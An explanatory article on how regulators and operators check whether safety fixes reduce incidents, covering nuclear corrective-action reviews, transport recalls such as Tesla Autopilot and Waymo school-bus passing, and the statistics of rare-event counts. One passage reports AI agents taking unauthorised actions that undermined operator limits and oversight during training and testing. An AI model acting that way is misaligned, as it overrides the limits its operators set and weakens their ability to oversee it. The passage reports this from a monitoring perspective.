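# Measuring whether safety fixes reduce incidents in high-hazard industries and at AI developers

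## What does it mean for a safety fix to have worked?

In high-hazard industries, such as nuclear power, aviation, chemical manufacturing, pipelines and offshore drilling, one failure can kill many people or contaminate a stretch of land or sea. After an accident or near miss, the company normally investigates, settles on a cause, changes a piece of equipment or a procedure, and records the problem as closed. Whether accidents of that kind then became rarer is a separate question, which takes longer to answer and which organisations often don't ask. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question.

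### The basic terms

An *incident* is an unwanted event that caused harm or broke a safety limit. The exact criteria vary between schemes. One regulator might include every gas release above a certain weight, while another might include only releases that injured someone. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not, as when the pressure in a tank climbs towards its limit and an operator happens to notice in time. A *corrective action*, or fix, is a change an organisation makes to stop a known problem from recurring. *Closure* is the formal decision that a corrective action needs no further work.

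Incident counts mean little unless we know roughly how much activity there was. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, such as flights, reactor-years or miles driven, and the *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Suppose a fuel depot has four spills in a year with 2,000 tanker loadings, and four more the next year, when it loads 4,000 tankers. The rate has halved, from two spills per thousand loadings to one, and the depot's manager can fairly call that an improvement. The people who live next door may care more about the number of spills, which hasn't changed.

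The choice of exposure measure also matters. Accidents at take-off and landing are better measured per flight than per mile, because each flight has one take-off and one landing regardless of its length.

### Six things that "it worked" can mean

Someone who reports that a safety fix worked may be making any of six claims:

1. The organisation accepted the corrective action.
2. Staff carried it out.
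3. The new equipment or procedure functions as designed.
4. The dangerous condition became rarer.
5. Incidents became rarer.
6. Harm fell.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. For example, suppose a chemical plant keeps solvent in a pressurised tank. A spring-loaded relief valve on top of the tank opens when the pressure reaches a set limit, lets out a short burst of vapour and closes again. One night the valve opens during a pressure surge and sticks open. Vapour drifts across the yard for twenty minutes and two workers go to hospital. Investigators find corrosion inside the valve and recommend replacing it with one made of more corrosion-resistant steel.

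The plant's management accepts the recommendation and sets aside the money. Then the supplier runs late and the plant postpones its maintenance shutdown. A year later the old valve is still there, although the action has been "approved" the whole time.

A fitter might install the new valve after the workshop has set its spring for a different tank. The valve would then open only at a pressure that the tank could not survive. The work order would still be complete, and a photograph would show a new valve in the right place.

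Suppose instead that the spring is right, and on a test bench the valve opens at the limit and closes cleanly. But the investigators mistook a symptom for the cause. The pressure surges came from a faulty cooling controller that nobody fixed, so the tank still reaches its limit, and the plant still depends on the valve, as often as before.

Engineers now repair the controller, and pressure surges drop from ten a month to one. The plant's vapour releases still do not fall, because most of them came from hose couplings in the loading bay. The shift supervisors, reassured by the steadier pressure readings, have also stopped the hourly walks on which operators used to catch small leaks early.

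Finally, the plant also replaces the couplings, and releases fall from six a year to two. But the releases that stopped were small and hurt nobody. The two that remain are large, and more people now get hurt because the company has meanwhile moved its canteen next to the tank yard.

The evidence gets harder to obtain further down the list. A signature shows that managers accepted the action, and a visit to the tank shows whether anyone carried it out. Testing whether the valve works takes a morning. Finding out whether releases became rarer takes years of records and something to compare them with.

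### Checking the work and checking the result

An *implementation check* provides evidence that staff carried out the corrective action as described, while an *effectiveness check* provides evidence that the action reduced the problem it was aimed at. The bench test of the valve falls somewhere between the two, because it provides much stronger evidence than a signature but doesn't measure whether there are fewer leaks.

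The US Department of Energy's *Corrective Action Program Guide* (2006), optional guidance for its nuclear sites and laboratories, separated the two checks. (The department's directives catalogue lists it as since cancelled by a newer guide.) Managers track each corrective action to completion. Independent reviewers then check whether the actions together removed the causes of the original problem and will keep it from coming back. The department warned that each action could be effective on its own and the problem could still remain. Its list of reasons for failure fits the valve case rather well: investigators identify the wrong cause, they find the right one but choose too weak a remedy, or the organisation publishes a new procedure that its workers never understand.

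The department also described missing follow-up as one of the most frequently cited weaknesses in its own safety programmes, and reported the same complaint from other federal agencies and from industry. Its two examples were the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the discovery in 2002 that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. According to the department, people in both cases had already reported the underlying problem and taken corrective action, but nobody had gone back to verify the work or judge its effect. The department summarised two long investigations in a few lines, in a document written to promote follow-up reviews, so its account is better evidence that follow-up was missing than that a review would have prevented either event.

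The idea is still in use, although the guide is not. In *What exactly is an Effectiveness Review (ER)?* (2026), Berkeley Lab asks reviewers to confirm that a fix addressed the root cause, will last, and introduced no new risks. The last check is easy to forget. For example, if a new relief valve is heavier than the old one and slowly cracks the pipe beneath it, leaks through the valve may stop while leaks through the pipe begin.

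The laboratory also closes an issue before there is evidence of whether the fix worked. It typically completes an effectiveness review six to twelve months later, according to *Effectiveness Review Overview*, a presentation by its issues manager, Triplett. The wait gives the corrective action time to be challenged, according to EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors. A repaired relief valve, for example, is not challenged until the pressure in its tank surges. Even a year may be too short, because a leak that happens about once a decade would probably not recur within twelve months even if nobody had replaced the valve.

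### What would have happened anyway

That last difficulty arises because nobody can observe the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened over the same period without the fix. The fix's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual. A plant that compares this year's leaks with last year's is using last year as a stand-in for the counterfactual, which works poorly if anything else changed in between. Leaks may have fallen because orders slumped and the tank stood empty for half the year, or because workers stopped reporting the small ones. A sister plant that kept its old valves through the same slump would make a better comparison, if the two plants were alike to begin with.

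Because incidents accumulate slowly, safety managers also track other measures. A *lagging indicator* measures harm or failure that has already happened. A *leading indicator* measures conditions or safeguards that people think affect future incidents. *Program Evaluation and Improvement*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, advises employers to use both. Its lagging examples include the number and severity of injuries and the cost of compensation claims. Its leading examples include how long it takes to respond to reports, whether planned maintenance is completed, and whether corrective actions are completed promptly after an incident.

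Prompt completion of corrective actions measures implementation. A plant could score perfectly on it by installing valves on schedule, even if the valves did nothing to prevent incidents. A leading indicator is useful only to the extent that it is linked to later incidents, and someone has to establish that link separately.

### Why the effect on rare disasters is so hard to see

The most careful general statement of the problem is in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The report compares ways of writing safety rules, with case studies of pipelines and offshore oil and gas in four countries. The committee was especially interested in rules that require a company to run a safety management system, which means finding, ranking and controlling its own hazards. These rules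 target the overall risk of catastrophe and don't prescribe specific equipment, such as a particular valve.

The most obvious obstacle is that the incidents are rare. If a rule is meant to prevent something that hardly ever happens, we would expect several years without an incident whether or not the rule worked. Offshore explosions and capsizings also tend to come from combinations of circumstances peculiar to one facility, so a regulator may have no single dangerous condition to count before and after the rule.

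It is also difficult to isolate what the rule contributed. The National Academies point out that most companies already had some kind of management system when the US began requiring safety and environmental management systems offshore, so the rule's benefit is only what they improved because of it. Many drilling contractors work internationally. A firm based in the United Kingdom, which had required similar programmes for years, might have changed a good deal in response to the American rule or almost nothing, and a regulator would struggle to find out which.

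It is also hard to know what would have happened without a fix. The committee raises this problem about liability law, under which a company pays after an accident and so has a reason to prevent one. To measure the law's effect, a researcher would need to know what happens where no such law exists. Comparisons between countries offer some insight, but countries differ in many other ways that could account for the result.

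A regulator in this position could instead count something more common, such as injuries or near misses. The committee is wary of using injuries. Offshore regulators do have to reduce everyday harm from drilling, maintenance and helicopter travel, but success there may have little discernible effect on the factors that lead to a fire or an explosion. In discussing how regulators choose performance measures, it cites the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. The committee is more hopeful about near misses and other precursors. Data on these could help a regulator monitor a rule's effects, though their correlation with major accidents may be too weak to support a legally binding target.

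For management-system rules, even the implementation check is less reliable than it seems. A pipeline inspector with a checklist can verify that a particular type of valve is in place and working, but an auditor who reads a company's planning documents can't directly see whether anyone follows the plans. People in the offshore industry use the term "pencil-whipping" for thorough paperwork that has little relation to practice.

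The committee did not conclude from this that such rules fail. It cites research in which management-based rules appear to be associated with lower risk in some settings, and other research suggesting that their effect on behaviour may fade as planning becomes a paperwork exercise. It says these rules rest on a presumption that steady attention to emerging risks should make catastrophes less likely, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically". Regulators must still give reasons for their choices, and those reasons will often have to come from an understanding of how accidents happen rather than from accident counts.

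The argument is strongest for broad rules aimed at rare events with complicated causes. It is weaker for a problem like external corrosion of steel pipe, where regulators in the United States and Canada require a standard remedy, a low-voltage current that protects the metal. Because engineers understand the mechanism well, evidence that the equipment works is fair evidence that corrosion will cause fewer leaks. Leaks are also more common than major ruptures, so there are more events to count. How far down the list of six claims an organisation can get therefore depends on how often the event occurs and how well its causes are understood.

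### The same question for AI developers

AI developers encountered this problem in 2026, after their agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) took unauthorised actions during training and testing. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* gives a security-firm executive's count of about 30 such actions, disclosed by four companies between July and October. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary guidance on such events. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the guidance introduced the term *control incident* for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. The guidance has a matching definition of a near miss. A developer that tightens its controls after a control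 incident (developers usually call this a *mitigation*) is in the same position as the plant with the new valve. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies recommend, among other steps, confirming containment before agents resume work, which checks that the barrier functions. To learn whether control incidents then become rarer, the developer would also have to count them, count the agent tasks in which they could have occurred, and estimate how many would have happened under the old controls.

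## How do regulators and operators check that a fix was made and still holds?

The Department of Energy's 2006 guide explained in unusual detail how to run an *effectiveness review*. *Best Practice for Effectiveness Review* (Kontes and Pawlaczyk, 2022) updated the steps for the contractors who run the department's nuclear sites and laboratories. The advice in both documents is optional.

### An effectiveness review, step by step

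Suppose an electrician at one of these laboratories gets a shock from a cable that the drawings showed as dead. The laboratory writes a procedure requiring electricians to test every cable for voltage before touching it, and runs a training course on it.

The department advised managers to outline the review while they were still drawing up the corrective actions, and later to write a detailed plan that clearly defined success. For the electricians, the plan might require reviewers to watch twenty jobs and see a voltage test on every one. Writing that number down first helps because a reviewer who sees only seventeen tests may otherwise be tempted to call it good progress. According to Kontes and Pawlaczyk, some contractors set minimum criteria even earlier, while they are still working out what caused the problem.

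The department wanted reviewers who understood the work and had no part in the original problem or the fix, and it suggested bringing in outsiders. The 2022 guidance is less strict. Kontes and Pawlaczyk say that an independent reviewer "might be a better choice", depending on how serious the issue is, and they list the process owner (the person who runs the activity under review) among the possible reviewers. The manager who sponsors the review usually writes the plan and should also agree to the results. A site could therefore follow this advice and still let the people who chose the fix decide how to test it and whether it passed.

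The review date should depend on how often the conditions behind the problem recur. If the fix is meant to ensure that a monthly task gets done, Kontes and Pawlaczyk suggest that the process owner monitor the task for a few months and hold the review the following quarter. They advise the wait of six to twelve months for problems with no regular cycle. The department gave the example of a fix that reviewers can best judge at an annual emergency exercise. If the exercise is eight months away and the review is due in six, the manager may postpone the review. In the electricians' case, the review should wait until they have had time to come across several cables with wrong drawings.

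Reviewers then collect evidence, and most start with documents. These can confirm that the laboratory issued the new procedure, withdrew the old one and trained the right people. The department accepted that paperwork may not show whether a fix works, and recommended using it to cross-check other evidence. For a training programme, it suggested that reviewers also sit in on the course, test what the trainees know and watch them apply it.

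Watching people at work gives better evidence. The department thought it might even be better than a formal test, because the work isn't staged. That seems a little optimistic, since an electrician who is being watched will probably remember to test the cable. A formal test is still useful for situations that seldom arise. For example, reviewers could build a practice panel with a deliberate error in the drawing and see who catches it. They can also ask managers and workers open questions in interviews and check the answers against what they have seen.

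Kontes and Pawlaczyk also tell reviewers to check numerical data for a significant improvement in performance that coincides with the fix, and to ask whether people or automated systems collected the data and whether anyone's judgement affected it. This simple before-and-after comparison is the closest the review comes to estimating the fix's effect, and it does not estimate what would have happened without the fix.

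Reviewers need not examine every corrective action, but the department advised them to widen the sample if the first few showed problems.

### What a recurrence proves

Kontes and Pawlaczyk advise reviewers to check that the conditions behind the original event are gone, rather than relying only on whether the problem came back. For example, a year without an electric shock proves little if shocks are rare, but reviewers can find out right away whether electricians still trust the drawings.

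A similar event after a fix doesn't prove that the fix failed either. The department and its contractors both warn that the later event may have a different cause. This is logically correct, but an organisation that defines the original cause narrowly enough can classify almost any later accident as a new problem.

At the end of a review, reviewers rate the corrective actions as effective, partially effective or ineffective. The department also allowed an "indeterminate" rating when the dangerous conditions had not come back and nobody could simulate them. Kontes and Pawlaczyk's guidance has no such rating. Reviewers can rate a fix that has not been in place long enough as partially effective or ineffective, and the site should then schedule another review several months later. This keeps reviewers from treating missing evidence as success, but it makes it harder to tell a fix that failed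 from one that nobody has been able to judge.

If the fix failed, the reviewers record why and recommend new or revised actions, which go back into the site's system for tracking problems. If the contractor had reported the original problem to the department as a breach of the department's rules, the contractor also updates that report or files a new one. The department advised examining the whole process that produced the corrective actions if several of them prove ineffective.

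### Why engineered fixes tend to last longer

Kontes and Pawlaczyk want reviewers to examine, among other things, how a site controls its hazards "from a hierarchy of control perspective". The *hierarchy of controls* is a ranking that safety engineers use to compare kinds of fix. Eliminating the hazard ranks highest, for example by removing the old cable. Substitution is second, such as replacing the cable with a low-voltage one that can't give a dangerous shock. Engineering controls are third, such as an interlock that cuts the power when someone opens the cabinet. Administrative controls, which include procedures, training and warning signs, are fourth, and protective equipment such as insulating gloves is last.

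The laboratory's new voltage test is an administrative control, so it depends on each electrician remembering it on every job, whereas an interlock works regardless of how tired or careful the electrician is. If electricians test 99% of cables and handle 5,000 a year, they still touch 50 untested ones. That rate is also likely to fall, because people who took the course leave, and those who skip the test usually come to no harm, since most of the drawings are right.

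Engineered controls can also fail. Interlocks wear out, and workers bypass them when they slow the job down. The hierarchy of controls is a rule of thumb about how controls fail, and it can't predict how many injuries a particular interlock will prevent. But reviewers can use it to decide where to focus. A training fix probably needs repeated checks, while an interlock mainly needs inspection and maintenance.

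### What nuclear inspectors check

Commercial nuclear plants in the United States run their own corrective action programmes, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects. A plant's staff may log thousands of problems a year, from a broken lamp to a failed safety pump, so the inspectors take samples. Under NRC Inspection Procedure 71152, inspectors based at the plant screen new entries, look for trends and choose a few issues to follow in depth. For those issues, they check whether the plant described the problem accurately, searched for the same fault elsewhere and fixed it as quickly as the risk required. Traditionally, a visiting team has also examined the whole programme about every two years.

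The NRC inspects a plant more closely after a more serious finding. It grades findings by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. A white finding normally leads to a supplemental inspection under Inspection Procedure 95001, and worse results lead to broader inspections under related procedures. The plant investigates first. NRC inspectors then judge whether the plant understood the root causes, whether it established how far the problem extended, and whether its corrective actions should prevent a repeat. They also check that the plant has defined measures for judging later whether those actions worked.

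Some corrective actions may still be plans when the NRC's inspectors arrive. The inspectors therefore mainly assess the plant's reasoning, and the NRC can be satisfied before the problem has had much chance to recur. A May 2025 executive order also directed the NRC to rework its reactor oversight process and reduce unnecessary burdens, so inspections may not remain as frequent or thorough as they have been.

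### What it means to close a recommendation

Accident investigators usually see less of a fix than inspectors do. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and the Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents at chemical plants and refineries. Both make recommendations to companies, regulators and trade associations but cannot force anyone to adopt them.

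Both boards track responses to their recommendations. When a company reports that it has acted, staff compare its evidence, such as a rewritten standard or a new procedure, with what the board asked for. The board can then mark the recommendation "Closed" with acceptable action. This checks implementation, sometimes rigorously, but doesn't require evidence that accidents became rarer. Such evidence is often impossible to get because the recommendation followed a single explosion. Both boards can also close a recommendation as unacceptable when the recipient won't do what they asked, so counting all closed recommendations as completed fixes gives too high a number.

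The Chemical Safety Board's future has been in doubt since the White House proposed abolishing it in its fiscal 2026 budget request. Abolishing the board would remove the body that follows up on its open recommendations.

A closed investigation can be even weaker evidence of a fix than a closed recommendation. In April 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ended its investigation of a Tesla feature that lets users move a parked car by smartphone. Cars using it had hit gates, garage doors and other parked cars at low speed, with no reported injuries, and Tesla had sent out several software updates. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, NHTSA cited the updates and the low frequency and severity of the incidents as its reasons for closing the case. It added that closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

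### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA sometimes goes back to check a remedy. When a manufacturer recalls vehicles, it describes the defect and the remedy to the agency, then reports each quarter how many vehicles have received the remedy. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy is adequate, it can open an investigation called a *recall query*.

It did so with Autopilot, the Tesla system that controls a car's speed and steering while the driver supervises. NHTSA's investigators had analysed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated, leaving 467. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA's summary closing this investigation, concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it while doing too little to keep their attention on the road.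 It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part.

Tesla filed the recall, numbered 23V-838, on 12 December 2023. It covered about two million cars, and the remedy was a software update with five parts:

- Drivers got the option of switching on Autopilot with a single pull of the control. With this option enabled, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control, and the car slows noticeably.
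- Autopilot required more attention from drivers approaching traffic lights and other traffic controls away from highways.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched it on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warning text became larger and moved higher up the screen.

Much of this consists of better reminders, which rank low in the hierarchy of controls. The change to the steering override is closer to an engineered control because it changes what the car does. But Tesla left it off by default on cars already on the road, and NHTSA's testers found that drivers could change the setting while driving.

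NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 recalled Tesla cars, or 98.8%, as remedied by the end of 2025. This figure measures whether the fix was installed and doesn't include any data on crashes.

NHTSA opened its recall query, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons, which included crashes in updated cars and the results of the agency's preliminary tests. NHTSA gave details on 6 May in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The agency's test centre had covered the cabin camera, which helps to monitor the driver, and compared cars with and without the update. It could not identify any difference in how the sequence of driver warnings began.

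Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that the letter showed the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. He may be right, but the letter isn't enough to establish that, because the test was preliminary and covered one condition. The warnings could have improved when the camera had a clear view. The result is still a problem for Tesla, because a driver who wants to look at a phone has a good reason to cover the camera.

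The letter also listed 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, sorted into the same three types as the 467 earlier ones.

| Type of crash | Before the recall | In updated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit a vehicle, object or person ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of control on a wet or slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled the automatic steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
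| Total | 467 | 20 |

The percentages are almost identical. We might have expected the mix of crash types to change if one part of the update had worked much better than the others, although 20 crashes are too few to rule out such a difference. The mix would also stay the same whether the update had halved every type of crash or done nothing.

We can't tell from the totals which of those possibilities is right, because they don't account for how far people drove. NHTSA opened its query about four and a half months after the recall, while the earlier crashes had accumulated over a longer period. We need to know how many miles people drove the updated cars with Autopilot on. Suppose, for illustration, that the old rate was 0.05 relevant crashes per million miles. If people had driven 200 million miles with the update, 20 crashes would be 0.1 per million miles, twice the old rate. If they had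 driven a billion miles, 20 crashes would be 0.02 per million miles, 60% below the old rate.

In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing mileage. It wanted monthly figures from January 2021 to the recall, with and without Autopilot in use, and weekly figures after the recall, with the Autopilot miles split between cars that had the update and cars that didn't. The split is useful because both groups would have driven through the same weather and traffic in the same week. The agency also asked whether Tesla had ever calculated how much parts of the remedy would reduce crashes.

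Tesla had released other updates outside the recall, including one meant to reduce crashes in which cars hydroplane on wet roads. If those crashes became rarer, it would be hard to tell which update caused the drop, even with good mileage data. Tesla had also changed the settings of the extra monitoring that follows activation, so the remedy itself varied somewhat over the period.

The query shows no sign of having been closed as of November 2026, but no recent document confirms that it is still active. The 20 crashes show that the update eliminated none of the three types.

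### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such buses, then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, dated 20 August and widely deployed in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as being in the way, and the car would move off. The first known case was on 22 September.

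Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, after noticing that these events had become more frequent. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the correction between 5 and 17 November. It announced a recall on 5 December, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and filed it on 10 December. By then all 3,067 affected vehicles had the new software. Waymo owns all of them, so it did not have to follow up with customers. It reported no collisions and 12 related traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

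Waymo had fully implemented its school-bus fix before the recall formally began. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made its vehicles perform better around school buses than human drivers do, but his statement included no school-bus figures to support this.

The school district in Austin, Texas, was not persuaded. It had counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its school buses since the start of the school year, and wrote that five of these came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, because the district wrote on 20 November, three days after Waymo finished the installation. The district's count had reached 20 by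 1 December, it told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

The clearest case came after the winter holiday. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent a query to a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB also lists a case two days later in which a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route.

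For the children on the pavement, the problem had therefore recurred. But the account of 12 January describes a different fault from the one Waymo recalled. In September the software had mistaken a waiting car for an obstruction, whereas in January the car stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo could reasonably say that it had corrected the fault in its recall filing, but not that its cars had stopped passing school buses, which was the purpose of the recall for anyone outside the company. The January case also shows why a software remedy doesn't always belong high in the hierarchy of controls, since the safeguard at that moment was the judgement of one person watching a video feed in a different state.

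Six vehicles passed the bus during that same stop, and only one was a Waymo. This complicates the comparison with human drivers, because Waymo's cars could break the law less often than people do and still break it fairly often.

NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 into whether Waymo robotaxis were still running school bus stop signs after a fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency acted because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will examine both whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

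Both statements are hard to interpret without exposure data. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo corrected it, while NHTSA has had most of a year since then to collect further incidents. If there were ten illegal passes a month before the fix and three a month afterwards, two months at the old rate would give 20 incidents and eight school months at the new rate would give 24. Most incidents would have come after the fix, even though it had cut the monthly rate by 70%. With different numbers, the same majority could mean that the fix had achieved nothing. The majority does show that the fix did not end the problem.

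Waymo's months without a citation include the summer holidays, when there are few school buses to pass illegally. An illegal pass also leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues the penalty.

Encounters with a school bus that has its lights flashing would be a better measure of exposure here than miles. NHTSA noted in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, but most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus. The number of illegal passes per thousand encounters could be compared before and after 17 November 2025. Waymo's engineers must have had a similar rate in October 2025, when they saw these events become more frequent, but the company's recall filing contains no rate for either period.

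## How many incidents does it take to see a real reduction?

Suppose Waymo published its rate of illegal passes per thousand school-bus encounters, and the rate was lower after the fix. Luck could still explain the drop. Incident counts vary from year to year even when nothing about the work has changed, and small counts vary the most in proportion to their size.

### How much a count varies by chance

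Statisticians usually start with the *Poisson model*, which applies when incidents happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If a site averages λ incidents a year, the probability of exactly n incidents in one year is

λ^n × e^(−λ) / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is the square root of λ. A fuel depot that averages eight spills a year will therefore have between five and eleven in most years. It has a 14% chance of exactly eight spills in a given year and a 10% chance of four or fewer.

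Now suppose the depot has eight spills one year, fits new hoses, and has four the next year with the same number of tanker loadings. The 10% figure assumes that the true average was exactly eight, but the first year may have been unlucky, so it is better to start from the total of 12 spills. If the hoses made no difference, each spill was equally likely to happen in either year, so the number in the second year behaves like the number of heads in 12 coin tosses. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 794 have four heads or fewer, so chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable about 19% of the time. For the chemical plant whose vapour releases fell from six a year to two, the figure is 14%.

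The 19% is one-sided, meaning it counts only falls. Counting equally large rises as well gives 39%. Researchers normally use this two-sided figure because a fix can make things worse, and by convention they call a result *statistically significant* if the figure is below 5%. With 12 spills in total, the depot would need a fall from ten to two to meet that threshold.

The 19% is how often useless hoses would give a result this good, not the chance that the hoses are useless. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from a cut of almost 90% to an increase of more than 85%. This evidence is therefore too weak to show whether the hoses worked.

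The same reasoning works when the two periods have unequal exposure. The hypothetical Waymo figures in the previous section were 20 illegal passes in two months before the fix and 24 in eight school months after it. If the fix had done nothing, each pass would have had a one-in-five chance of falling in the first two months, so we would expect about nine of the 44 there. The chance of 20 or more falling there would be about one in 8,000.

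### How many incidents are enough

The *power* of a study is the probability that it will find a significant change if the fix really has the effect researchers are looking for. Researchers often aim for 80%. A study needs roughly 46 expected incidents in the period before the fix to have 80% power to detect a true halving of the incident rate, at the two-sided 5% level and with equal exposure in both periods.

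This number comes from an approximation. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 0.5, whatever the average count, so the difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The true difference must be 2.8 times that, which is 1.96 to reach the threshold for significance plus 0.84 so that four studies in five pass it. If λ is the expected count before the fix and the fix halves it, √λ − √(λ/2) must therefore be about 1.98, which gives a λ of about 46. The same method gives the requirements for other effects, though it is rough for the smallest counts.

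| True reduction | Expected incidents before the fix | Expected incidents after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,341 |
| 25% | 219 | 164 |
| 50% | 46 | 23 |
| 75% | 16 | 4 |

A depot with eight spills a year would need almost six years of records from before the new hoses and almost six from after to have a good chance of detecting a halving in spills. With one year on each side, its chance would be about one in five at best. A company with ten such depots would need about seven months on each side if it fitted the same hoses at all of them and added up their spills.

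A longer record from before the fix also helps, but only up to a point. Even if the depot knew its old spill rate exactly, it would still have to wait nearly three years after the fix, long enough for about 23 spills at the old rate.

Significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the real reduction. With 12 spills in total, a result is significant only if the split is ten to two or better, so a depot that halves its underlying spill rate can get a significant result only if its recorded cut is at least 80%. Managers can make this worse by looking at many measures and reporting the best one. If a site tracks 20 unrelated types of incident, there is as much as a 64% chance that at least one will change "significantly" in a year when nothing real has happened.

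All these figures are optimistic if incidents come in clusters, for example because a cold spell cracks several hoses in the same week, since counts then vary more than the Poisson model allows. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) used a *negative binomial* distribution, which allows for this extra variation, to model injury counts from the records of 24,910 US mines between 2006 and 2017. The mines averaged 0.34 injuries a year that led to lost or restricted working days. If every mine had had the same steady risk, the standard deviation would have been about 0.58, but it was 1.92. Large differences in mine size probably explain much of the gap. If the variance is twice what the Poisson model predicts, a study needs about twice as many incidents, for example 92 instead of 46.

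### When there are no incidents at all

If no incidents occur in N independent trials after a fix, the true probability of an incident in each trial could still be as high as about 3/N. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If each trial has probability p of an incident, the chance of seeing none in N trials is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, which is why 3/N is the 95% upper limit.

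The reviewers in the electricians' case planned to watch 20 jobs and see a voltage test on every one. If they did, the rule would give an upper limit of 3/20, or 15%, on the share of jobs where electricians skip the test (the exact figure is 14%). At 5,000 cables a year, about 700 could still go untested. To support a claim that electricians test at least 99% of cables, reviewers would have to watch about 300 jobs without seeing a missed test. Similarly, if an AI agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a control incident, the true rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as three per thousand.

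The trials have to be independent and typical. Watching one careful electrician 20 times is much weaker evidence than watching 20 different electricians once each.

The rule also applies to periods of time. If a plant replaces a valve that leaked about once a decade, it would need about 30 years without a leak to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all. If it had ten identical tanks, it could collect 30 years of data in three years by combining their records.

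### Why bad years are followed by better ones

Organisations usually start with the site that has just had a bad year, which makes almost any fix look effective.

Suppose a company has 100 depots, each with a true average of four spills a year. In a typical year, about five of them will have eight or more by chance. Head office sends those five a safety poster, which has no effect. The next year they average about four spills, so the poster seems to have cut spills by at least half. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency for an unusually bad count to be followed by a more ordinary one, with or without a fix.

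Real depots differ in risk, so a bad year is partly bad luck and partly a sign of a more dangerous site. Road-safety researchers face the same problem, because highway authorities tend to rebuild junctions after a run of crashes. Ezra Hauer, a Canadian engineer, advocated a correction called *empirical Bayes*, which combines a site's count with the average for similar sites.

Suppose a junction had 10 crashes last year, while similar junctions averaged four. The method assumes that the true averages of these junctions follow a *gamma distribution*, a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative. The curve has a shape parameter, which is higher if the junctions are more alike. Here the shape is 2, which means that the junctions differ a lot: their true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.8 crashes. The method gives the peer average a weight of

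shape / (shape + peer average) = 2 / (2 + 4) = 1/3

and gives the other two-thirds to the junction's own count. The expected number of crashes is therefore (1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 10) = 8.

So we should expect crashes to fall from 10 to eight even without a fix. If engineers install a new signal and the junction then has five crashes, a simple comparison with the original 10 gives a reduction of 50%, but comparing with the expected eight gives 38%. If it has eight, the best estimate is that the signal had no effect, even though crashes fell by a fifth.

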